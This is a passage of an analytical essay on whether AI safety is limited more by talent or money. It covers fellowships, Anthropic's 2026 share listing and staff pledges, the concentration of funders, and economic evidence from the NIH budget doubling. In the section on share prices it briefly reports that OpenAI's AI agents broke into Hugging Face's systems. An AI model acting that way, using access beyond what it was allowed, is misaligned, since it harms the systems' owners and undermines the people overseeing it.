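Money can help if it pays for supervision. A donor could pay researchers to supervise an extra junior colleague, or hire research managers, who organise and guide other people's research. The review describes these managers as particularly hard to find, although a good manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher. Some people applying for research jobs might do more good by managing, but fellowships rarely train them for it and the field gives managers less recognition than researchers.

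Progress in AI may make the problem worse. According to the review, recent developments have moved demand further towards experienced staff. An employer that gives routine work to an AI system has less reason to hire beginners, but someone still has to train the senior researchers it will need later.

### Operations and policy

By the end of the 2010s, a shortage of operations staff had eased as organisations recruited from outside effective altruism. In 2026, the difficulty was in filling senior roles. The review relies on unpublished data and five interviews with senior operations professionals, which suggest that people able to become a head of operations or chief of staff are especially scarce. An organisation without one may be unable to take on several researchers, even if it has the money to pay them.

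Many advertisements for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Employers want experienced people who are committed to reducing the risks from AI, but mostly find committed beginners or experienced people with little interest in the cause. They can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but prefer people already in it for jobs such as managing a research programme. Few fellowships are designed for generalists, and research fellowships tend to reject them.

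The review went further and found "close to no pools" of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety, apart from people who had organised effective altruism groups. A commenter strongly disagreed, pointing to environmental, labour, religious and civil rights movements with decades of experience recruiting and organising people. This is a good point. These people would need time to learn about AI, but employers can't know how much time without approaching them.

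Evidence about policy jobs is thinner. The review identified 15 to 20 fellowships in AI policy and governance and gave a guess of several hundred graduates a year in total. Some fellowships left places empty despite plentiful applications. Employers particularly wanted experienced political operators and people who understood both the technology and government, such as someone who could turn a method for testing AI models into a workable regulation. But the most complete public account of what governance employers needed dated from 2023, before much of the growth in AI policy.

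People with both technical and policy knowledge take longer to train because they need experience in both fields. A machine-learning researcher can learn from a book how a bill becomes law, but not which official will read a memo. Many of the jobs are also in Washington or Brussels, which rules out candidates who cannot move there.

### What the field's leaders think

In February 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed people attending its Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders and prominent thinkers on risks that threaten humanity's future. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. The main questions were:

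- What is the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100? The median answer was 25 per cent.
- By what year is there an even chance that AI could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy? The median was 2033.
- Should people working on these risks put more or fewer resources into each of several problems? Respondents answered on a scale from −2 to +2.
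- Which of 14 areas of work most need significantly more resources? Respondents could choose up to three.

None of these questions was about whether talent or money was scarcer. The organisers said attendees broadly agreed that talent was the constraint, but they based this on memos attendees had written for the event and did not publish how many memos took this view. Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the summary, which the organisers then checked. This is much weaker evidence than the 2017 and 2018 surveys, in which employers rated both shortages.

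The sample was also selective. A critic estimated that the invited group represented about 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk, and worried that widely read memos had influenced the answers. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes had determined which ones became prominent. This reply addresses only part of the criticism, because people invited from similar circles may agree without influencing one another.

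Only 15 per cent of respondents chose technical safety research as one of the areas most in need of significantly more resources, which put it tenth of 14. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations came top. One respondent thought it was much more important to attract experienced people who could lead organisations than beginners. The fellowships were therefore producing many people for work these leaders ranked low, while the leaders wanted expansion in areas where public evidence about hiring was poor.

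### Where money is still short

The main funder could not easily pay for much of the work these leaders wanted to expand. Coefficient Giving told prospective donors that it could typically direct them to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, partly because Good Ventures was not well placed to support every area. Coefficient Giving was trying to attract donors, so it had a reason to make these opportunities look good. Still, if the claim is right, a project can be short of money even when the field's largest donor has plenty.

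*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (Todd, 2025) listed work that Open Philanthropy did not fund, or funded only in part. Todd guessed that many organisations in the affected categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that they had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in a recent Survival and Flourishing Fund round. These gaps result from the concentration of funding, because another large donor with different restrictions could close many of them.

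American law creates one of the clearest gaps. Private foundations cannot pay for election campaigns, and they face tax penalties if they earmark grants for lobbying, though they can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying. Individuals can donate to campaigns and lobbying groups, but cannot deduct these gifts from their taxable income. Someone with $5,000 to give may therefore be able to fund work that a large foundation cannot. Longview named American policy advocacy as an underfunded priority in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for one of its funds.

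Organisations that test AI companies' models could charge those companies, but would then depend on the businesses they were supposed to judge. An evaluator that refuses company money has to find donors instead, and a stricter one might also refuse donors who own shares in AI companies. That would exclude the OpenAI Foundation, which the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts will give $250 million in 2026, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The funding available to such an evaluator has therefore grown much less than AI safety philanthropy as a whole.

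Some organisations outside the United States avoid American money because it could damage their standing with their own governments. Todd thought there were probably more than 20 think tanks in this position. A larger American grant would not solve their problem, because they need donors in their own countries, and someone has to spend time finding those donors.

Independent work in China is even harder to support from abroad. Since 2017, Chinese law has required foreign non-profits to register with the police or file temporary activities through a Chinese partner. A Chinese group that takes American money may also look like a tool of American policy, and even a foundation with a billion dollars can do little for a group that cannot safely accept its grants. Relying on the Chinese government instead leaves a group less free to criticise it. Longview has supported discussions between China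 and the United States on AI and arms control, which are easier for a foreign donor to fund than a permanent research group inside China.

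## Late 2026: Anthropic's share listing and plans for spending far more

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. Its founders and many of its staff had promised to give away much of their stock, so funders who already struggled to hire enough grantmakers had to prepare for far more money.

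### What the donors have promised

The seven co-founders have made the largest pledge, to give away 80 per cent of their equity. At the offer price, that is worth $112 billion, according to an Associated Press report on the news site KSL. The same pledge was worth about $38 billion in February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion.

Anthropic is also putting 5 per cent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares to charities of their choice, and the company will add three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. The technology site TechCrunch, cited in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, estimates the staff pledges at about $23 billion and the matching shares at about $53 billion. TechCrunch seems to have assumed a price of about $95 a share, so the table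 converts its figures to the offer price.

| Promise | Value at $83 a share | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Each founder |
| Public Benefit Fund | about $70 billion | Anthropic |
| Staff pledges | about $20 billion | Each employee |
| Company match, for pledges made before 30 September | about $46 billion | The employee whose gift it matches |

The total is about $248 billion, or 17 per cent of the company. Anthropic itself expects roughly 20 per cent of its shares to go to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

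The founders' pledges are voluntary and they can withdraw them, as Dagens PS' *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out. A founder who keeps a fifth of a $20 billion stake still has $4 billion, so none of them is likely to withdraw for lack of money, but they could change their minds about how soon to give or to what. Employees may also fail to follow through. Those who do can put their shares in a donor-advised fund, an account from which donors can recommend grants later but can't take the money back. The money may sit there for years.

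The Public Benefit Fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not an independent foundation. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, by Sultan and Shah, reported that the plan still needed shareholders' approval when Anthropic announced it in October. Anthropic had not yet explained who would govern the fund. The board can choose to add another 2 per cent of Anthropic's shares each time Anthropic's value rises by half, starting at about $124.50 a share.

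Nobody has set aside a fixed share of any of this for AI safety. One example Anthropic gives of what the fund might do is "direct distributions to specific populations", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), and the fund's first announced commitment is $200 million to study AI's effect on workers. At least one co-founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children, according to the US Treasury secretary. Coefficient Giving raised its own commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July because it expected much more money for that kind of charity.

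TechCrunch's interviews with staff and charities suggest that effective altruist groups and AI safety research will do well from employees' donations. But Anthropic employs 5,300 people, and just over 60 current and former employees have taken Giving What We Can's pledge to donate a tenth of their income. The number of pledges is a poor measure of what people will do with sudden wealth, but it is a reason not to assume that the staff as a whole are effective altruists.

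### When the money can move

Employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must commit to the number of shares, price and date of any sale at least 30 days ahead, and many of them 60 days ahead. The largest single release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes no later than the 180th day, in mid-May 2027, according to the prospectus schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock before spring 2027.

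The founders have to wait longer, 365 days, to sell most of their stock, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. But Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold more than $280 million of shares to the underwriters the day after the listing. A tenth of their combined proceeds would exceed everything the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its lifetime.

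The delay gives funders some months to hire and plan, but it also leaves the value of the pledges dependent on the share price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reported that the shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $82.78, just below the offer price, by 24 November.

### The OpenAI Foundation and the projection of $40 billion a year

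The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, so it has no pledge to keep. It holds about 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $220 billion when investors valued the company at about $850 billion earlier in 2026. The foundation was expected to give $250 million to AI safety that year, about 0.1 per cent of the stake's value. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed its own listing, so the foundation cannot sell its shares on a public market.

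Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026) stresses in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the figure is a modelled projection and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated at least $37 billion a year in a blog post that May.

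The two figures are close, but they may rest on similar assumptions about how fast donors will give. The Anthropic promises and the OpenAI Foundation's stake come to about $468 billion, and $40 billion is 8.5 per cent of that. American private foundations must distribute about 5 per cent of their assets a year. Other people with AI fortunes will give too, which lowers the rate of giving required. But Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Adam Nash expects AI workers to give faster than earlier donors did, but he runs a company that sells them donor-advised funds.

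The projection also covers giving to every cause. Still, just 2.5 per cent of the $40 billion would give AI safety another $1 billion a year, about what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI safety in 2026. A more cautious calculation assumes that Anthropic's founders, staff and fund give away 5 per cent of their $248 billion each year and that a tenth of that goes to AI safety, which would bring the field about $1.2 billion a year.

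### More grantmakers and more regrantors

Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, described spending philanthropic money as hard and "not an automatic step". Some charities can identify a specific obstacle and pay to remove it, but AI safety has no obstacle that is so easy to remove with money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, found that many recipients would need mobile phones, so it raised money for a supply chain to provide them at about $15 each.

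Funders could hire more grantmakers, but many of the best candidates are experienced researchers, and each one who moves leaves junior colleagues without a supervisor. Coefficient Giving expected to give away about $14 million per member of its AI safety staff in 2026. At that rate, giving away another $2 billion a year, or 5 per cent of Berger's projection, would take about 140 more people, which is more than all the large funders employed between them. Funders could manage with fewer by making bigger grants or checking them less.

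Some of the new grantmakers could work for individual donors instead of institutions. An employee who suddenly has $20 million to give away has no staff to read proposals. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds research on wild animals' welfare, thinks the philanthropic advisers he knows may matter more than the couple of Anthropic employees he has met. He said anyone who could find a new donor's email address would be "knocking down their door". Independent advisers might back projects that the main funder has overlooked or cannot support, but they will add little if they all recommend the same well-known organisations.

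Regranting could expand faster, because researchers can recommend grants without leaving their jobs, but it works best with small budgets. Two hundred regrantors with $500,000 each would distribute $100 million, a twentieth of the $2 billion in the example above. With $10 million each, they could distribute the full $2 billion, but the work would become a full-time job and regranting would lose its appeal. One suggestion is to let volunteers vote on projects, roughly as volunteers run Wikipedia. That would spread the reading among many people, but votes tend to favour projects the voters have already heard of, and in a field this small many voters would know the applicants or work with them.

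### Paying for results

A funder can avoid much of this judging by offering a set payment to whoever achieves a stated outcome. Supporters point to the Ansari XPRIZE, which from 1996 offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-person craft into space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams from seven countries spent more than $100 million on the attempt before one won in 2004.

An advance market commitment rewards companies for supplying a product, rather than for being the first to develop it. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, if the vaccines met a set standard. By 2020, three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received them.

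Advocates have proposed a prize of at least $100 million for reaching a hard technical goal in AI safety, and standing bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for smaller results, such as reproducing a paper's central claim or building a working benchmark. In an invented example of a price guarantee, an outside audit of an AI model costs $1 million, but AI companies will pay only $400,000. Donors promise the missing $600,000 for each of the first 50 audits that meet a published standard, which creates enough demand for someone to start an auditing firm. The donors pay at most $30 million, and nothing if no audit qualifies.

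All this depends on defining the goal in advance. Judges can easily tell whether a craft has reached space twice, but would find it much harder to tell whether a method will keep a future AI system under control. A team could pass almost any test without solving the underlying problem. Even a clear goal can go unmet, as happened with the Google Lunar XPRIZE for landing a craft on the Moon, which nobody won.

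The supposed tenfold return on the Ansari prize came at the expense of the teams, which together spent at least $90 million more than the prize was worth. Some had rich backers or hoped to build a business on the technology. A researcher who needs a salary can't work for years on the chance of a prize, and much safety research will never have customers. Prizes would therefore tend to attract AI companies and others who already have money and computing power. The smaller bounties are more promising, especially for checking published results, because the work takes little time and an expert can verify it.

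### Large grants to found organisations

In autumn 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders to start ambitious projects in technical AI safety or the infrastructure it needs. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale, with more for exceptional teams with a strong record. The maximum for the first stage is a little larger than the $1.5 million group grant Marius Hobbhahn proposed in 2023. His proposal lacked a second stage like Tailwind's, which gives small groups that do well the money to expand.

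Splitting the money into stages also lets a grantmaker watch a team spend $2 million for a year and learn more than it could from reading the team's proposal. The grantmaker can then make one decision about $20 million instead of forty about $500,000.

The difficulty is finding staff. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, including computing, a $20 million grant would employ about 33 people for two years. Fifty such grants would cost $1 billion and employ more than 1,600 people, but the whole field had only about 1,100 in the 2025 count. Fellowship graduates could take many of the junior posts, but the founders and research leads would come largely from existing groups, which would then have to replace them. Organisations that recruit from outside the field avoid some of this problem. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, is founding an institute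 that aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians for AI safety by January 2027 and 30 to 100 by September 2027. It will take a few years to find out whether they are good at safety research.

Another suggestion is to copy Y Combinator, an investor that offers the same $500,000 deal to 250 to 300 start-ups at a time and decides within weeks. Standard terms would save a lot of negotiation. But Y Combinator can tolerate being wrong about most of its companies because customers and later investors soon reveal which ones are worth more money. A safety funder would have to work that out for itself, so it would make first grants faster but need more time to decide which projects to fund again.

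### A field that depends on AI share prices

Much of the money for overseeing AI companies now depends on how highly investors value those companies. Stan gives the example of Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. They moved that stake into a non-profit in 2025, so they will not profit from it personally, but its value still depends on Anthropic's. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, also invested early in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares. A fall in AI stocks could therefore reduce the wealth behind all these funders at once.

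In the cautious calculation above, an 80 per cent fall in Anthropic's share price would cut the field's new income from $1.2 billion a year to about $250 million. Such a fall is plausible, because the shares sell at about 40 times the company's past year's sales and it made an operating loss of $567 million in its third quarter.

AI shares could crash for reasons other than slower AI progress. Investors' worries in November included rising interest rates and competition from cheap open-weight models. If those models took Anthropic's customers, donors who hold its shares would lose money just as capable AI became harder to control. The reply that a crash would probably come when progress had slowed, leaving the field with more time and less need for money, is therefore only sometimes right.

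Funders can protect grants they have already promised, though not future donations. Suppose a funder with $100 million in shares promises a research group $25 million a year for four years. It sells $25 million of shares to make the first payment, and then the price halves. The remaining shares are worth $37.5 million, half of what it still owes. If it had sold everything before making the promise, it could have paid in full. That arrangement is better for a group that has to sign leases and employ people, but the funder may regret missing the gains if the shares double.

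### How far the comparison with FTX holds

The value of the Anthropic founders' pledge tripled in nine months, and others are already making plans that depend on the money, though most of it has yet to reach a charity. People made similar plans around FTX's money before the company collapsed in 2022. One commenter guessed that hundreds of people had made career sacrifices because of that money. A graduate who joins a new organisation in 2027, relying on a two-year grant, takes the same kind of risk.

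The comparison with FTX is poor in other ways. FTX had been using its customers' deposits, and when it failed almost nothing remained of Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. Anthropic has to publish its accounts, and anyone can look up its share price. Even after an 80 per cent fall in the share price, the founders' pledge would still be worth about $22 billion, more than Todd's 2021 estimate for all of FTX's founders and staff.

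The risk of clawback is lower too. Employees who donate their own shares aren't giving away the company's property, so Anthropic's creditors would not normally have a claim on the gifts if the company later failed. Seven founders and thousands of employees make the decisions, so one person's disgrace would not end the giving. But because they all own the same stock, having many donors gives little protection against a fall in its price.

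The fall in technology shares in 2022, which cut Open Philanthropy's assets by 40 per cent, may be the better precedent. That loss involved no fraud, and grantees could not have avoided it by investigating their donor.

### Donors tied to one company

Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the groups that test Anthropic's models, criticise its policies or want governments to restrain it. Critics worry that employees who share an employer, friends and advisers will tend to value the same work, even if no donor ever asks a charity to change a report. Groups whose research helps AI companies build safer products would grow, while groups that want the companies to stop, such as the protest movement PauseAI, would get little. The critics compare this with drug companies paying for research on their own medicines, where the results can favour the sponsor even if every researcher is honest.

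There are good replies to this concern. Anthropic employees disagree with one another, and some may fund their employer's critics. Donors no longer gain from a rise in the price of shares they have given away, although most will keep some shares. Groups that refuse employees' money can turn to other funders of AI safety work, such as the British government and some older American foundations, but may have to stay smaller than groups that accept it.

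The concern is most serious for evaluators. Anthropic has said that it and the consulting firm Accenture "expect to invest at least $1 billion" over five years in capacity for independent evaluation of AI. That is a lot of money for a neglected kind of work, but Anthropic is one of the companies to be evaluated.

These donors may also prefer technical research to advocacy, because it resembles what many of them do at work and is less likely to embarrass a colleague. Yet in February the field's leaders had ranked advocacy well above technical research among the areas that needed more resources. The Public Benefit Fund will not correct this imbalance, because Anthropic has ruled out using its equity for lobbying or political giving, but individual employees could still fund advocacy themselves.

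One critic has proposed a test. The critics will have a strong case if, within five years, Anthropic shares supply more than 40 per cent of the money for AI safety non-profits, and groups that recommended binding limits on AI companies have grown more slowly than the rest. They will have been wrong if most of the money comes from outside the industry and some of the research has led to binding limits on Anthropic. The growth comparison would need care, because a group can also grow slowly when its work is weak.

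### Political money

Some people who want more spending on AI policy don't welcome a sudden large increase. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that political money helps when it reaches candidates with a range of views, but does harm when it visibly comes from one industry and supports one strategy. Such money gives opponents something to campaign against and leads politicians who might have taken an interest in the subject to avoid it. Leicht thinks heavy spending by the industry has already put some candidates off talking about AI.

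His main example is a draft law from members of Congress Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have put the strictest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the government's testing centre. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as the industry wanted. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. That group has ties to the political network Public First. Anthropic donated to an arm of the network, Public First Action, whose aims include opposing federal limits on state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards.

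Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and the groups had a case for refusing it. They expected growing public concern about AI to bring a better offer, and their allies, including child-safety campaigners and trade unions, would not have accepted the trade. Leicht's more general point holds whether or not they were right. A politician who cares about AI safety but disagrees with these groups about state laws currently has few organisations to turn to, and a donor with the same views has few to fund.

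He would like donors to support a wider range of groups, including some that work with politicians the existing groups cannot reach. More groups would also mean more AI money in politics, and opponents may not care which groups the money passes through. The new groups would also need experienced political staff, and employers in the field already find such people hard to hire. Most Anthropic employees will be able to sell much of their stock by late spring 2027, less than a year before the first presidential primaries of 2028.

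## How research fields respond to a rapid rise in funding

Most of the evidence in this debate comes from people who work in AI safety or fund it. Economists have studied the same problem in much larger fields, where governments supplied the money and kept records of pay, grants and careers.

### How much of the money goes into pay

If researchers are the only input, spending on research equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay. A funder who spends more may therefore get more researchers, or only the same researchers at higher pay, as Romer (2001) points out in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*. The outcome depends on how many more people do the work when pay rises. The table shows what happens when a salary budget doubles.

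| Extra researchers for each 1 per cent rise in pay | Change in researchers | Change in average pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Up 100 per cent |
| 0.14 per cent | Up 9 per cent | Up 84 per cent |
| 1 per cent | Up 41 per cent | Up 41 per cent |
| 4 per cent | Up 74 per cent | Up 15 per cent |

The second row uses an empirical estimate from economists who linked inventors to the stock-market value of their patents. They found that a 1 per cent rise in the expected payoff in a field attracted only 0.14 per cent more inventors to it. A patent's value is not a salary, so this is only a rough guide to the effect of higher pay. Vipul Naik and the people who answered him in 2014 did not use any such estimate when they argued about higher pay.

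In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) estimated how federal research spending affected the pay of American scientists and engineers between 1968 and 1994, using wages from the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey. Between 1980 and 1984, as the United States expanded its military, federal research spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of the economy. Goolsbee's estimates, which Romer reports, imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 per cent.

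Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reports that pay also rose for mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not for civil, mining, industrial or chemical engineers, who did little defence work. The difference makes the finding more convincing, because a general boom would probably have raised pay for both groups.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If those estimates treated every dollar as extra research, between a quarter and a third of the research they counted never happened. Forbes ASAP claimed that most of the money went into salaries, but that would make the conventional estimates more than 100 per cent too high, and Goolsbee's own summary refers only to "a significant fraction". He also found that employers who received no federal money had to pay the higher wages too, and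 so could afford less research.

Something similar may be starting in philanthropy. *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* (Sharp, December 2026) describes funders with new AI wealth recruiting from non-profits and development organisations at salaries those employers cannot match. A charity with no AI donor has to compete with these offers or lose staff.

Unlike physics in the 1980s, AI safety is a small field, with perhaps a thousand people, that recruits from a far larger one, machine learning, so it can grow for some time without changing market salaries. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, which suggests that more beginners would join at current pay. Supervisors and experienced grantmakers are probably closer to the top of the table, so money spent on recruiting them will mostly raise their pay, unless it brings people back from AI companies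 or keeps them from leaving.

Safety researchers also need computing power, which a funder can buy without waiting for new researchers to be trained. Equipment made up only 5 to 7 per cent of American university research spending in the 1990s. If computing makes up a larger share in AI safety, Goolsbee's result will overstate how much new money goes into higher pay.

### The doubling of the American health research budget

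The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, increased its yearly spending from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Adjusted for consumer price inflation, spending rose 76 per cent, compared with 40 per cent over the previous decade. The budget then almost stopped growing, and by 2007 it was 6.6 per cent smaller in real terms than in 2004.

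*What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) followed what happened to applicants for the NIH's standard grant, which pays for a scientist to run a laboratory.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from people without an earlier grant | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Grants to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
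| Applications from previous grantees | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Grants to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

In 2006, both groups won fewer grants than in 1998, although the NIH had about twice as much money before adjusting for inflation. One reason is that its grants had grown. Between 1997 and 2003, the average award for a new project rose by 59 per cent, while the number of these awards rose by 30 per cent. Inflation explains part of the increase in size, but the NIH used much of its new money to give more to each project.

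Young researchers suffered most when growth stopped. In biomedicine, a senior scientist runs the laboratory while graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) do most of the experiments. During the doubling, the number of postdocs rose quickly, but the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. Much of the increase came from postdocs born abroad, about half of whom had trained in the United States. About three quarters of postdocs had gone on to academic jobs in the 1970s, but by the 2000s no more than 20 to 30 per cent could expect a position in academic research.

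The doubling of the NIH budget did not cause all of this. The average age at which scientists won their first standard grant had been rising for decades, from 35 in 1970 to almost 43 in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen blame the NIH for not using the extra money to reverse that trend.

When grants became harder to get, scientists wrote more applications. The average winner of a new award had submitted 1.7 proposals in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. The extra applications took time away from research and overloaded reviewers. They also make the number of applications a poor measure of a field's growth. The Long-Term Future Fund received more applications after FTX collapsed, and some of the increase may have come from the same people trying more funders.

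The money's effect on science is harder to determine. The number of American biomedical papers kept rising steadily after 1999, with no obvious acceleration. An earlier study by Jacob and Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. The grant had only a small effect on how much they published, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. It may have been small because many of the unsuccessful applicants found other money. Neither result rules out that the doubling produced better papers, and nobody knows what would have happened without it.

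Freeman and Van Reenen explain the damage to careers with a model that economists use for investment in factories. The number of scientists this year equals last year's number, minus those who leave, plus new recruits. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5 per cent leave each year. It needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 scientists in five years, it must recruit about 271 a year. It then needs only 100 a year to stay at that size, so nearly two thirds of the openings for beginners disappear. If the field took 20 years to double, it would recruit about 128 a year before cutting back to 100.

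Fast growth also adds disruption, because opening five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as opening one. Suppose disruption rises with the square of the number of research groups a field adds in a year. Adding 20 groups in one year would then cause 400 units of disruption, while adding five a year for four years would cause 100.

The slower plan delays the average group by a year and a half. This loses 15 per cent of the groups' potential work over ten years, which may be acceptable to avoid the disruption, but 37.5 per cent over four years. A funder who expects transformative AI within a few years therefore has one more reason to accept disruption than the NIH had. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter version of Freeman and Van Reenen's argument in Issues in Science and Technology, acknowledges that sharp increases are sometimes better than steady growth.

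Short timelines also weaken their case for favouring young scientists. They argue that recipients learn from doing the work a grant funds, and that young scientists have more years to use what they learn. Someone who expects AI to do most research by 2033 would give those later years much less weight.

AI safety fellows resemble the postdocs of the doubling years, since donors can pay for thousands of them much faster than the field can create senior jobs. Fellows risk less than postdocs did, because fellowships last months rather than years and people who know machine learning can usually find other work. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to every grant for a reserve that universities could use to support researchers when budgets stop growing. Such a reserve could be more useful in AI safety, where much of the money depends on the share prices of a few companies.

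### Why a firm cannot simply buy faster growth

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that rapid expansion is difficult even for a firm with plenty of money, because it takes the time of managers who already know the firm and have worked together. The firm can hire people who have managed elsewhere, but they learn how it works only by working in it, with help from the existing managers. The number of managers who already know the firm therefore limits how fast it can grow at any one time, but not its eventual size, because newcomers who have settled in can help with the next expansion.

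Suppose managers can spend 20 per cent of their time training new managers, and training each one takes half a year of an experienced manager's time. Ten managers then have two years of training time between them each year, enough for four newcomers, so the management team can grow by 40 per cent a year. A larger budget does not change this directly, but it can help if the firm uses it to relieve managers of routine work or to hire people who need less training.

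Coefficient Giving's technical team looks like a counterexample, because it tripled in a year and its members believed their grants were as good as before. On the numbers above, absorbing two newcomers for every existing member would have taken all of the existing members' time. But the team looked for people who already knew the field and needed little teaching. Its limit became recruitment rather than training, and when it hired Jake Mendel, no other candidate was left.

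Anthropic's growth is harder to reconcile with Penrose's theory. The company grew from about 40 people in April 2022 to 5,300 in late 2026, almost tripling every year. Many of those people sell products or build software, work that thousands of other companies have trained people to do. Few companies train people to research how to control AI systems more capable than humans, so an organisation doing that research has few places to recruit from. Redwood Research's decision to shrink in 2023, after planning to grow quickly, is closer to what Penrose would predict, although an organisation can shrink for many reasons.

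Donors can avoid the limit on one organisation by funding new ones, as Project Tailwind does, though this weakens existing groups when their staff leave to become founders.

### Counting the people and the money

Stephen McAleese, who estimated the field's spending in 2023, also estimated that it had about 400 people in 2022, 300 of them in technical work. In 2025 he counted about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical jobs. By these figures, technical staff grew by 26 per cent a year and non-technical staff by 71 per cent. The latest figure, 1,400 in 2026, is one reader's rough estimate, which a Coefficient Giving grantmaker thought too low.

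The 2025 count is less reliable for earlier years, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been its current size. For example, he counted 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010. He estimated about 50 researchers across the field for 2015, but someone who was in the field then remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Overestimating the past makes growth look slower, which affects the 21 per cent annual growth rate he calculated from the whole series. Comparing his 2022 and 2025 totals makes growth look faster, because the later list includes organisations that the earlier one missed.

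Both counts leave out many people who do safety research without working for a safety organisation, particularly in universities. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI thought it had about 18 technical safety staff, while McAleese listed 10, and also noticed that many Chinese groups were missing. But some entries are too high. A member of one Cambridge centre guessed that only a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on risks from highly advanced AI.

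Philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown faster than the number of people working on it. The table combines McAleese's figures for the four main funds in 2022 with the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s figures for the largest funders in 2025 and 2026.

| Year | People | Philanthropic grants | Grants per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 400 | $117 million | $290,000 |
| 2025 | 1,100 | $525 million | $480,000 |
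| 2026 | 1,400 | $1.73 billion (expected) | $1.2 million |

Between 2022 and 2025, funding grew about 4.5-fold and the number of people 2.75-fold. If the bulletin's forecast for 2026 is right, funding will more than triple in one year, while the number of people may have grown by about a quarter. In the illustrative field described earlier, a fourfold rise in funding per person would make an extra person about 16 times as valuable relative to extra funding.

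The real change is probably smaller. A grant made in 2026 may pay for several years of work, and the largest may go to organisations that have hardly begun hiring. Computing costs have also risen, and many of the people in the table work for companies or governments and never apply for a grant.

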